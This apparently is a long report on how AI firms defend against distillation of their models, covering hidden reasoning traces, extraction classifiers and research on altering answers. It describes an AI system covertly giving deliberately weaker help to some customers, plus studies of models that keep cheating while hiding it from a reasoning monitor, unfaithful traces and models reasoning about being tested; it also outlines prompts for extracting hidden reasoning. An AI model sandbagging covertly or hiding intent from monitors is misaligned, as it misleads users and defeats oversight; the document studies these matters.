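| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Created since 31 August 2026 | No |

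Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. The rule about accounts targets resellers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that was banned. If thinking blocks worked in any account, the network could move a banned account's transcripts to a new one and keep extracting the reasoning. The rule also protects honest customers, since a leaked transcript may have private information in its encrypted parts.

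Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to weaker ones. A less guarded model might otherwise reveal that reasoning.

Preserved thinking interferes with some ordinary software. During a long task, a coding agent may add reminders, change the available tools, or replace the early part of the conversation with a summary to save space. Each of these can alter what came before a thinking block. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarize the conversation and change tools, both still in beta when it wrote the help page. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, don't need to change anything, so the extra work falls on independent developers, some of whom compete with those applications.

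Preserved thinking also affects research. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Claude's recommendation about a job applicant depends on the applicant's name. The auditor could keep Claude's earlier reasoning, change only the name and ask for the recommendation again, but preserved thinking prevents this. The auditor can start a new conversation with the other name, but Claude will then write new reasoning, and a different recommendation could come from the name or from chance differences in that reasoning. Repeating each version many times would separate the two, but it would cost more.

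### Classifiers, bans and charges

Other distillers leave the conversation intact and ask the model to give its reasoning in another form. Wallstreetcn gives two examples that Anthropic says it has blocked: asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and asking it to write that reasoning inside particular tags. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to look for such attempts on most of its main commercial models.

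Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the general design, which the company developed to block dangerous requests. A classifier that uses little compute checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first can raise many false alarms because it only refers requests and does not refuse them. Suppose it refers 95% of real extraction attempts and 5% of innocent requests, and the second then blocks 95% of the attempts and 2% of the innocent requests it receives. Together they would block about 90% of attempts and 0.1% of innocent requests, and the second would check only about a twentieth of the traffic.

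Anthropic puts the real false positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguards against biological weapons. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt, and it tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged customers for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Distillers who try hundreds of phrasings now pay for each blocked request, but so do customers whose innocent requests are blocked by mistake.

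OpenAI uses similar defences. Its API drops the later reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, whereas Anthropic's returns an error by default. OpenAI's classifiers also check the instructions a model sends to outside software, since a distiller could have the model copy its reasoning into them. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need an average of about 500 tries for one success, up from about two. Real attackers learn from their failures and invent methods the test does not include, so 500 is probably too high.

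### How large the effect was

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before.

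The difference between the two versions matters because a company that can no longer extract Claude's reasoning may still collect its answers and summaries, and Anthropic's own experiment suggests that these can produce a strong student model. The online description of Anthropic's post goes further still, saying that the company has reduced "the rate of distillation by more than 90%", but a fall in stolen reasoning tokens does not establish this.

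The range is also wide. If distillers had been extracting a billion reasoning tokens a day, they would now get between 10 million and 100 million. At the higher figure, they would need ten days to collect what they once took in one, which a patient company could accept. Anthropic cannot count extraction it doesn't notice, either. If some distillers found a method that its classifiers miss, the measured amount would fall even though they were still getting traces. This is plausible because Anthropic may already have missed much of Alibaba's traffic in June.

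Anthropic says the defences cost it "meaningful revenue" (Wallstreetcn, in Chinese) because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers have to update their software, and that the classifier blocks a very small share of legitimate requests, which the affected customers still pay for.

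### What a false positive rate of 0.1% means

Even if a classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, its wrong blocks can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million requests are attempts to extract reasoning. A classifier that detects 90% of the attempts blocks 9,000 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the other 99,990,000 requests, it blocks about 100,000 legitimate ones, and only about one block in 12 is correct.

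In general, if a fraction $r$ of requests are extraction attempts, and the classifier blocks a fraction $d$ of those and $f$ of the innocent requests, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

The result depends heavily on $r$. With the same hypothetical classifier and 100 million requests:

| Extraction attempts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
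|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | about 100,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | about 100,000 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | about 99,000 | 90% |

Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months, so distillation attempts may be much more common than in the first row, at least during a large campaign. The number of wrong blocks hardly changes from row to row. But if the defences drive distillers away, correct blocks will become rarer and the classifier will score worse on this measure, even though it worked as Anthropic wanted.

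The risk of a wrong block also grows with the number of requests. A coding agent may send 1,000 requests during a large task. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong block, the agent would have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since researchers' requests resemble distillation more than most customers' do. Suppose 1% of innocent requests come from teachers, auditors and researchers who ask Claude to set out its working, and the classifier blocks 5% of theirs and none of anyone else's. The overall error rate would be 0.05%, well within Anthropic's limit, but these people would have one request in 20 blocked and still pay for it. Anthropic could show whether this is happening by publishing separate error rates for different kinds of use, without explaining how the classifier works.

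### What outsiders lose

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hidden reasoning on practical grounds. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a developer who sees it in time can intervene before the agent deletes something. If the trace is hidden, the developer finds out only when the agent acts. A summary may help, but one that reduces 20,000 tokens to 300 discards at least 98% of the text. A second model decides what to keep, and the developer cannot check what it left out.

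After an accident, the developer still cannot read the agent's reasoning, because the transcript contains it only in encrypted blocks. The firm that made the model can read them, but that firm might be at fault for the accident.

Academic researchers have partly adapted by studying open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read. They can find general patterns this way but cannot establish whether Claude or GPT shares them. Findings about weaker models are a poor substitute because failures in the best models could do the most harm.

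In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI firms, universities and public bodies argued for reading models' reasoning as a safety measure. Today's models must do much of their hard thinking in text because they cannot fit a long chain of steps into the calculations behind a single token. A model that plans something elaborate and harmful will therefore often write down part of the plan. Korbak and his colleagues called this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because it would disappear if developers trained models to write innocent-looking traces or built models that reason in numbers instead of words.

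The developer can monitor the traces without showing them to the public, and secrecy may even help, as OpenAI argued in 2024. If customers read every trace, a firm has a commercial reason to train the model to make the text polite and reassuring, which could remove the signs that a monitor needs. OpenAI's researchers showed this danger in March 2025, when they penalised a model for mentioning its intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less.

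But a firm's own monitoring does not provide outside oversight, because a firm that finds its model has considered deceiving users can decide whether to tell anyone and how to describe it. Korbak and his colleagues wanted developers to measure how well monitoring works on each model and publish the results. Outsiders who see only summaries of the model's reasoning cannot check those measurements.

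### Whether the traces are worth reading

If traces do not reflect how a model reaches its answers, outsiders lose little when firms hide them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces reflect a model's reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it only 25% of the time, and R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models cheated more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned it.

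Those tests mostly involved shortcuts that need no working out. A model can pick the option a hint points to without mentioning the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and found that the traces almost always revealed them. This fits Korbak's argument, since the model needed to write out the steps to use the hints.

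In OpenAI's research on cheating, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of a class of cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. A trace that describes a plan to cheat is strong evidence of guilt, though the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence of innocence. An auditor who can read traces will still miss some problems, particularly quick biases such as a preference for certain names. But auditors lose substantial information when traces are hidden on long tasks that require planning, which companies increasingly use these models for.

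Faithfulness matters much less to a distiller, because a clear explanation of how to fix a bug can teach a student model even if the teacher model found the fix another way. Less faithful traces would therefore weaken the case for outside access but leave companies with much of their commercial reason for secrecy.

### Ways to let outsiders in

Firms could give raw traces to vetted researchers, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it let METR read GPT-5's traces, some of which included reasoning about whether the model was being tested. Apollo Research, another group that tests models for deception, studied the traces of OpenAI's o3 and published extracts, including passages in odd, barely readable language. A summary would probably have put these passages into ordinary English, so readers would not have known that the trace was becoming hard to interpret.

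Access like this poses little risk of distillation if researchers work on the firm's own systems and agree not to train models on what they read. But the firm chooses the researchers and can stop inviting those who embarrass it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to a very large online platform's data, and the platform must then provide it. A similar rule for reasoning traces would make access depend less on the firm's goodwill, though regulators would have to decide which foreign researchers to trust, and the vetting could take months.

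Firms can more easily accept government institutes, because they already handle secrets and do not sell models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. It includes tests of whether the model can control what it writes in its reasoning or evade a monitor, and an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which presumably needed access to the traces. An institute could also compare a random sample of traces with their summaries and report how often the summaries left out something important, which would help everyone who has to rely on the summaries.

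However, a security institute cannot replace independent researchers. It has a limited staff, its priorities follow its government's, and a firm that gives it access voluntarily can withdraw that access. A university group might also want to study questions that no institute would prioritise, such as how a model reasons about patients who speak poor English.

Publishing samples would reach the most people. OpenAI did this when it announced o1, printing complete traces for a handful of problems that it had chosen. Such examples show what reasoning looks like but say little about rare failures. If a worrying pattern appears in one trace in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 traces, from

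$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

Publishing that many traces would also help distillers, since the Shanghai group noticeably changed a model's behaviour with about 5,000 solutions from o1. A firm could publish a small random sample and let researchers examine a much larger one under supervision. An outsider should draw both samples, because a firm that picks its own could leave out embarrassing traces.

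None of these remedies helps a developer whose agent has just deleted a database. To help that developer, the firm would have to decrypt the traces from the incident on request, perhaps through an independent examiner. Firms would risk little by offering this, because a few traces from one failed task would be of little use to a distiller.

### Distillers turn to Gemini

When Anthropic published its defences in October, it warned that distillers could move to models with weaker protection. They appear to have done so. Later that month, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that GPT-6 Astra had become Chinese labs' favourite target, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the companies using it. OpenAI described its stronger defences on 20 November. By early December, Gemini was the favourite, according to The Information's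 *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, which cites people with direct knowledge.

*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for two of its newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, in patterns that resembled distillation by Chinese companies. Google DeepMind has banned suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures. Google has not commented publicly, and the account of its response comes from two people familiar with internal discussions, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

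The order of events fits the explanation that each firm's defences drove distillers to the next firm. But distillers also follow new releases, as MiniMax did with Claude, and GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models were new when they became popular targets, so some of the movement would probably have happened anyway. Comparable figures from the three firms for the same weeks, including how many suspected distillers disappeared from one service and turned up at another, would help separate the two causes.

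If defences caused much of the 90 to 99% fall in distillation at Anthropic, distillation as a whole fell by less, perhaps only slightly. A firm acting alone can still protect its investment, since rivals that train on Gemini are no longer copying Claude's particular strengths. It achieves much less for safety, because a student model that learns hacking or biology from Gemini is as dangerous as one that learns them from Claude. Its customers also have to put up with hidden reasoning traces, broken software and wrongly blocked requests.

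The incentives make joint action difficult. Distillers pay for access, so the firm with the weakest defences gains their business. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic described doing nothing as the easier course. In February, Anthropic had already written that "no company can solve this alone" and called for a coordinated response from AI firms, cloud providers and policymakers. Even if all three American firms had equally good defences, distillers could still learn from open-weight models that show their reasoning in full. Distillers would learn less from those models, so the firms would keep some advantage as long as their own models stayed ahead.

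## Experiments that alter a model's answers so that others learn less from them

Hiding a model's reasoning takes something away from everyone who would have read it. Researchers have therefore looked for text that a firm could show to all its customers but that would be of little use to a distiller. The ideal answer would serve its reader as well as before and teach a student model less. Jiang expresses the two halves of this aim as numbers:

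$$\text{distillation effectiveness} = \frac{S(\text{student, altered answers})}{S(\text{student, ordinary answers})}, \qquad \text{cost} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher, altered})}{S(\text{teacher, ordinary})}$$

Here $S$ is the score on some test. If a student scores 60 after training on ordinary answers and 30 after training on altered ones, the distillation effectiveness is 0.5. If the alteration lowers the teacher's score from 90 to 81, the loss to its customers is 0.1. A firm wants both numbers to be low.

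### Antidistillation sampling

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed raising the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The firm cannot know which student model a rival will use, so it tests the harm on a small model of its own, called the proxy.

The firm first measures how badly the proxy does on a set of problems, which gives a loss. It then works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would raise that loss fastest, and makes a second copy of the proxy with that change. Before the teacher writes each token, both copies score every candidate, and the firm compares the scores:

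$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$p'(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

In these formulas, $v$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far, and $\theta_T$ and $\theta_P$ are the parameters of the teacher and the proxy. The gradient of the proxy's loss is $g$, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the small change. The temperature is $\tau$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

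$\hat\Delta$ is positive when the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the intact copy does. Training on such a token pushes the proxy towards the damaged copy, so the proxy's loss should rise. Calculating this change directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary, while the shortcut takes only two runs of the proxy.

Suppose the teacher would begin its reasoning with "First" 70% of the time, "Okay" 25% and "fiber" 5%, at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0, 0.5 and 1.5 for the three words, their probabilities become 52%, 31% and 17%. The teacher still usually starts with a sensible word, but about one time in six it now starts with an irrelevant one.

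Savani and his colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from R1 as the teacher, a smaller Qwen as the proxy and a Llama model, from a different family than the proxy, as the student. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its text worse to learn from. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student's accuracy below its level before distillation with the teacher still at 70% accuracy, while raising the temperature did so only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

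That is a large improvement on a crude method, but 70% is still a poor result for this teacher. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling on the same model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the defence reduced the Llama student's accuracy from 66.3% to 28.4% and the teacher's from 90.7% to 71.7%, so a paying customer would get about one extra wrong answer in every five. In Jiang's terms, the distillation effectiveness was 0.43 and the cost 0.21.

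The reasoning text also becomes harder to follow. In one trace that Savani and colleagues published, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the model had to work out a painter's monthly sales. The reasoning repeats the word "fiber" several times and then includes a statement that the model's main role is to provide "XML-RPC requests". The worked solution below it is clear and correct, so someone who read only the solution would notice nothing wrong. But a trace like this would be useless to a developer who relied on it to debug a program.

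### Rewriting the trace after the answer

The teacher's answer can stay intact if the text is altered only after the teacher has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) gave each finished trace to a second model, gpt-oss-120b. At first they told it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the final answer. They then used another model to generate better instructions, and kept the ones that did the most damage to three small proxy students. The most damaging instruction was to use dense technical language, "thereby obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

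The table gives the accuracy of three students on GSM8K after training on the original traces, the rewritten ones, or the final answers with no reasoning:

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Rewriting the traces ruined them as training material, but withholding them entirely would have protected a firm slightly better. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile only if readers get something useful from the rewritten traces, but the instruction that worked best aimed to make them harder to understand.

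The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the much larger rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. A firm protecting its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. In one trial, Ma and colleagues came closer to that situation by using gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

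In Li and colleagues' own method, Answer-then-Edit, a small model first reduces the reasoning trace to a list of short claims and records which claims depend on others. A program merges related claims into larger blocks. The teacher then rewrites the blocks as prose, under instructions to use a formal, dense style and leave out the step-by-step derivation. The method keeps the original final answer, so the teacher's accuracy does not change.

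On GSM8K, this lowered the Llama student's accuracy from 66.3% to 19.0% and a Qwen student's from 74.2% to 11.2%. The skeleton alone, with its claims strung together, lowered the Llama student's accuracy to 44.3%, so almost half the effect on that student came from leaving out detail. The editing roughly doubles the processing time, though antidistillation sampling is slower still.

Li and colleagues took the idea from cognitive load theory, an account of human learning that the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so good teaching material sets out its steps clearly and uses plain words. Answer-then-Edit deliberately makes the steps in a model's answers harder to follow and the wording less plain.

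### Teachers that are easier or harder to learn from

A firm could also change the teacher itself. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, used reinforcement learning to retrain two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, so that they maximised

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + \eta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C)\,\big]$$

$R$ is the reward for doing the task well, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models. The term with $\beta$ keeps the retrained teacher $\pi_\theta$ close to the original, $\pi_T$. The last term compares the teacher with a small model, $\pi_C$, that stands in for the student. A positive $\eta$ rewards the teacher for answering differently from the small model, which should make the teacher harder to learn from, while a negative $\eta$ rewards similar answers.

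Their results on one set of mathematics problems were:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Teacher made easier to learn from | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| Teacher made harder to learn from | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the original teacher (best of three methods) | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Student of the easier teacher | 52.3% | 61.5% |
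| Student of the harder teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

The teachers scored nearly the same on the test, but their students' scores differed by 36 to 40 percentage points. A firm could in principle train its own small models on the version that is easier to learn from and sell access to the harder one. The damaged students often reached the right answer, checked it again and changed it. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teachers the same text up to the right answer, the teachers kept that answer 89 to 95% of the time.

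This is the best result of the group, but the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, so the main experiments do not show whether the text that API customers get would impair students as much.

A student model damaged this way could also harm people who had no part in copying the teacher. A developer would probably notice a collapse this severe and discard the student, but might release one with a milder defect. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the technique to spread false information. Firms say they restrict distillation partly because copies are less safe, but that reason is hard to reconcile with a defence that makes copies less reliable.

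### Fingerprints that show where a student learned

A fingerprint lets the student learn from the teacher's answers but gives the teacher's owner a way to prove afterwards that it did. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older technique for marking machine-written text. A secret key and the last two tokens together determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", so the green half changes as the text goes on. The teacher is slightly more likely to choose green tokens, and a student trained on its answers picks up the same tendency.

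The older technique pushes all green tokens equally. Xu and colleagues' version uses a proxy model to concentrate on those that a student is likely to absorb:

$$\Delta_v = q_v\,(\mathbb{1}[v \text{ is green}] - L), \qquad L = \sum_{u \text{ green}} q_u$$

Here $q_v$ is the proxy's probability for token $v$, and $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens. The bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. If the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.4, "thus" 0.1 and "then" 0.5, and only the first two are green, the pushes are +0.2, +0.05 and −0.25. A green token whose probability under the proxy is close to zero gets almost no push.

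To test a suspect, the firm gives it many passages of text and looks at what comes next. If the model's weights are public, the firm can read off the probability of a green token directly. Otherwise it samples one token per passage and counts. A model that never trained on the marked answers should score about one half, because it has no connection with the key. The probability of an innocent model scoring as high as $g$ over $n$ passages is at most

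$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

With 10,000 passages, a score of 51% gives a bound of 0.14, which is weak evidence. A score of 52% gives 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 students trained on marked answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In their most realistic condition, the tester could not see the student's weights or training data, and the student came from a different family than the proxy. The test identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, while the older technique identified 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The formula gives a firmer guarantee, since a firm that accuses only when $p$ is below 0.001 will accuse at most one innocent model in 1,000. That stricter threshold will also miss more guilty models.

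The mark made the teacher less accurate. It scored 67% on GSM8K in this trial, compared with around 90% for the same model without alterations in the experiments on rewriting, though the settings differed. The mark was also harder to detect when marked answers made up less of the student's training data, as they would if a rival combined answers from several teachers.

Ma and colleagues used a cruder signal, with almost no loss of accuracy. They had the rewriting model insert an arbitrary equation, "x137 = 666", into 10% of the traces, and later checked whether students completed it. With 20 queries per test, they detected 99 to 100% of the students that had trained on marked traces, with false alarms in 0 to 2% of trials. But the equation is false or meaningless, and an honest customer may come across it in the middle of an explanation.

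A good fingerprint would supply some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's claim that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's reasoning. If Claude's answers had carried one, an independent examiner could hold the key, test Qwen's published weights and report the result. The test would show only that the text came from Claude, not whether the developer had collected publicly posted conversations, as Vicuna's developers did, or opened thousands of false accounts.

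A fingerprint is the least harmful of these alterations for researchers. A university group with permission to train on a model's answers could still do so, and the fingerprint would not be designed to weaken the student model.

### How well the defences hold up

Jiang compared nine versions of simpler alterations in *DistillGuard*. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the altered answers. The table gives the student's scores for the unaltered answers and the strongest version of each alteration, with the average cost to customers:

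| Alteration | Maths | Programming | Chat (out of 10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.10 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.31 |

Removing the reasoning from answers was the only defence that did the student model much harm, and only in mathematics. The student still learned to code under every defence, perhaps because a working program already contains the reasoning behind it. Jiang concluded that such defences are "generally insufficient to prevent knowledge distillation" and that firms should try other methods, such as watermarks.

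The measured loss of accuracy from removing the reasoning looks exaggerated. The teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though it had solved the problems before the defence removed the text. The filter may often have removed the answer along with the reasoning, which would also explain part of the student's decline. A firm that hides the reasoning but shows the finished answer should see a much smaller drop.

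Jiang's paraphrases did not reduce what the student learned, while the rewriting in the other two experiments reduced it severely. Jiang's student was already a capable chat model from the same family as the teacher, and Jiang did not test antidistillation sampling. But the more important difference is probably in how the text was rewritten. Jiang's paraphrasing model was told to keep the content, and Jiang suggests that any rewording that preserves both the meaning and the correct answer also preserves most of what a student can learn. In the other two experiments, Answer-then-Edit removes steps by design, and Ma and colleagues' instruction is meant to obscure them.

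Even the strong results depend on who is trying to learn. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that nearly all tests so far assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They argue that a fair test must specify three things:

- the query budget, or how many requests the distiller can make
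- the data budget, or how many different prompts the distiller has
- the interface profile, which covers what a customer can send, how the firm processes the output and what it sends back

They don't count anything the distiller does on its own computers against its budget, because the firm can't control it. They also want budgets to be based on what a real distiller could afford, rather than on the size of the researchers' test set. A useful minimum is the number of requests an honest customer would need. If a defence makes 30% of answers wrong, a customer would need about 1.43 attempts per question to get a right one, so a test with 5,000 prompts should allow the distiller at least 7,100 requests.

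The test interface should match the product the firm sells, and the firm should repeat the test whenever the product changes. Papers that propose a defence should also report results for several kinds of distiller. When Libon and colleagues applied this standard to antidistillation sampling, modest changes in the assumptions removed most of the protection measured in the original test. They warn that an untested defence may be worse than none, because regulators and lawyers could rely on it.

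In most of these experiments, the student also received no further training after it had copied the teacher. Real developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the defences work poorly afterwards. A firm that accepted a 20% loss of accuracy in its product to hold back rivals might therefore delay them only briefly.

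### Whether people would learn less too

These experiments assess the effect on readers mainly by checking whether the final answer is right, and sometimes also by having a second model evaluate the prose. None reports a test of whether people can still learn from the altered text.

Some patterns in a text may affect a model trained on it without affecting a person who reads it, because the model adjusts its parameters a little for every token while a person reads for meaning. A reader would not notice a slight preference for half of the vocabulary, or come to like owls by reading lists of numbers, as the student models did in the experiments on subliminal learning. But those patterns teach the student something extra. To stop a student from learning algebra, a firm has to spoil the part of the text that teaches algebra, which human readers also need.

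The results for text fit this view. Antidistillation sampling produced passages that a person could not follow, and paraphrasing that preserved the meaning gave no protection. Of the two methods that worked while keeping the prose fluent, one used an instruction to confuse non-specialists and the other applied a theory of how people learn in reverse. Human students would probably be affected too. The best evidence against this view comes from the retrained teachers, but their student models learned from probabilities that readers never see.

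Experts would cope better than beginners with rewritten traces, because they can fill in a missing step themselves. A model used as a judge rated the readability of Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for the originals. But such a model has trained on vast amounts of technical prose, so its rating is weak evidence of how well a 14-year-old stuck on a word problem would follow the rewritten traces.

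In a simple, direct test, researchers would give half of a group of pupils the original explanations and the other half the altered ones, then set both halves new problems to solve without help. If 60% of the first half and 50% of the second could solve a typical problem, a study with about 390 pupils in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a study, a firm has no good basis for telling schools that its altered explanations are as useful as the originals.

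For an auditor, even a clear and helpful rewrite can be a false record of the model's reasoning. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks which cells in the eye respond to dim light. In the original trace, the model goes through all ten options and twice admits to not knowing what a term means. The edited trace goes straight from rods and cones to the right answer and contains no doubts. In another example, about counting dogs' paws, the edited trace includes an arithmetic check that the original doesn't have. These edited traces would mislead an auditor who wanted to know how often the model verifies its work or how sure it is.

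These defences would also mislead researchers who measure a model. A team that tested Li and colleagues' teacher model on GSM8K with antidistillation sampling turned on would publish a score 19 points too low. Studies of a model's vocabulary, or of how much its answers vary between attempts, would partly measure the effects of the defence.

Xu and colleagues expect firms to alter answers only when a stream of requests looks like distillation, since ordinary customers would not tolerate the loss of quality. Researchers whose requests are mistaken for distillation could then get worse answers without knowing it, and may publish results based on them. If a classifier blocked their requests instead, they would at least know and could complain.

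### What a firm should disclose

A firm that shows a rewritten trace should not call it the model's reasoning or thinking. It is a new text about the same problem and should be labelled as one wherever it appears. The word "summary" is not enough, because readers expect a summary to leave things out for brevity. A customer who is paying to understand something needs to know if the firm has deliberately made an explanation harder to follow.

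The firm should also publish how much the alteration lowers its model's scores, measured on the answers customers receive. Otherwise it would be advertising a score of 90.7% while selling a model that scores 71.7%. It should say whether every account gets the same treatment, and it should not let a rewriting model add checks or doubts that were not in the original reasoning.

None of this requires the firm to reveal its proxy models, its secret key or the strength of the defence. Distillers would learn little from a general notice, since they can find out that a student model is weak by testing it. Telling a particular customer that the firm suspects distillation would help a guilty one adapt, but the firm can avoid this by openly refusing the request, as Anthropic does when its classifier blocks an attempt to extract reasoning.

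Firms have not always been open about such measures. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company's API was silently adding fake tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. Anthropic also limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI development in a way users could not see.

Li and colleagues propose showing the original traces to authorised users and the edited ones to everyone else. An authorised auditor could compare them and report how often the editing removed an expression of doubt or added a check the model never made. But the firm would decide who qualifies, and it would have little reason to include people who only want to learn. A school pupil is unlikely to be allowed to see a model's original reasoning on an algebra problem, and would lose more than most auditors from a deliberately obscured explanation.

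## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI development work

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to give deliberately weaker help to customers who were building advanced AI models of their own, without telling them. This limit did not target distillation, but Anthropic justified it with the same contract clause against competing products and some of the same worries about less careful rivals. As with other altered answers, customers could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best.

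### From launch to apology

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release Fable sooner. It expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

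Anthropic left a further safeguard out of its post and described it only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording, under which Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable ones. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first stage of training, on vast amounts of text), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, and users would see no notice of the limits.

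Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours, from developers of open models and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI firms use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

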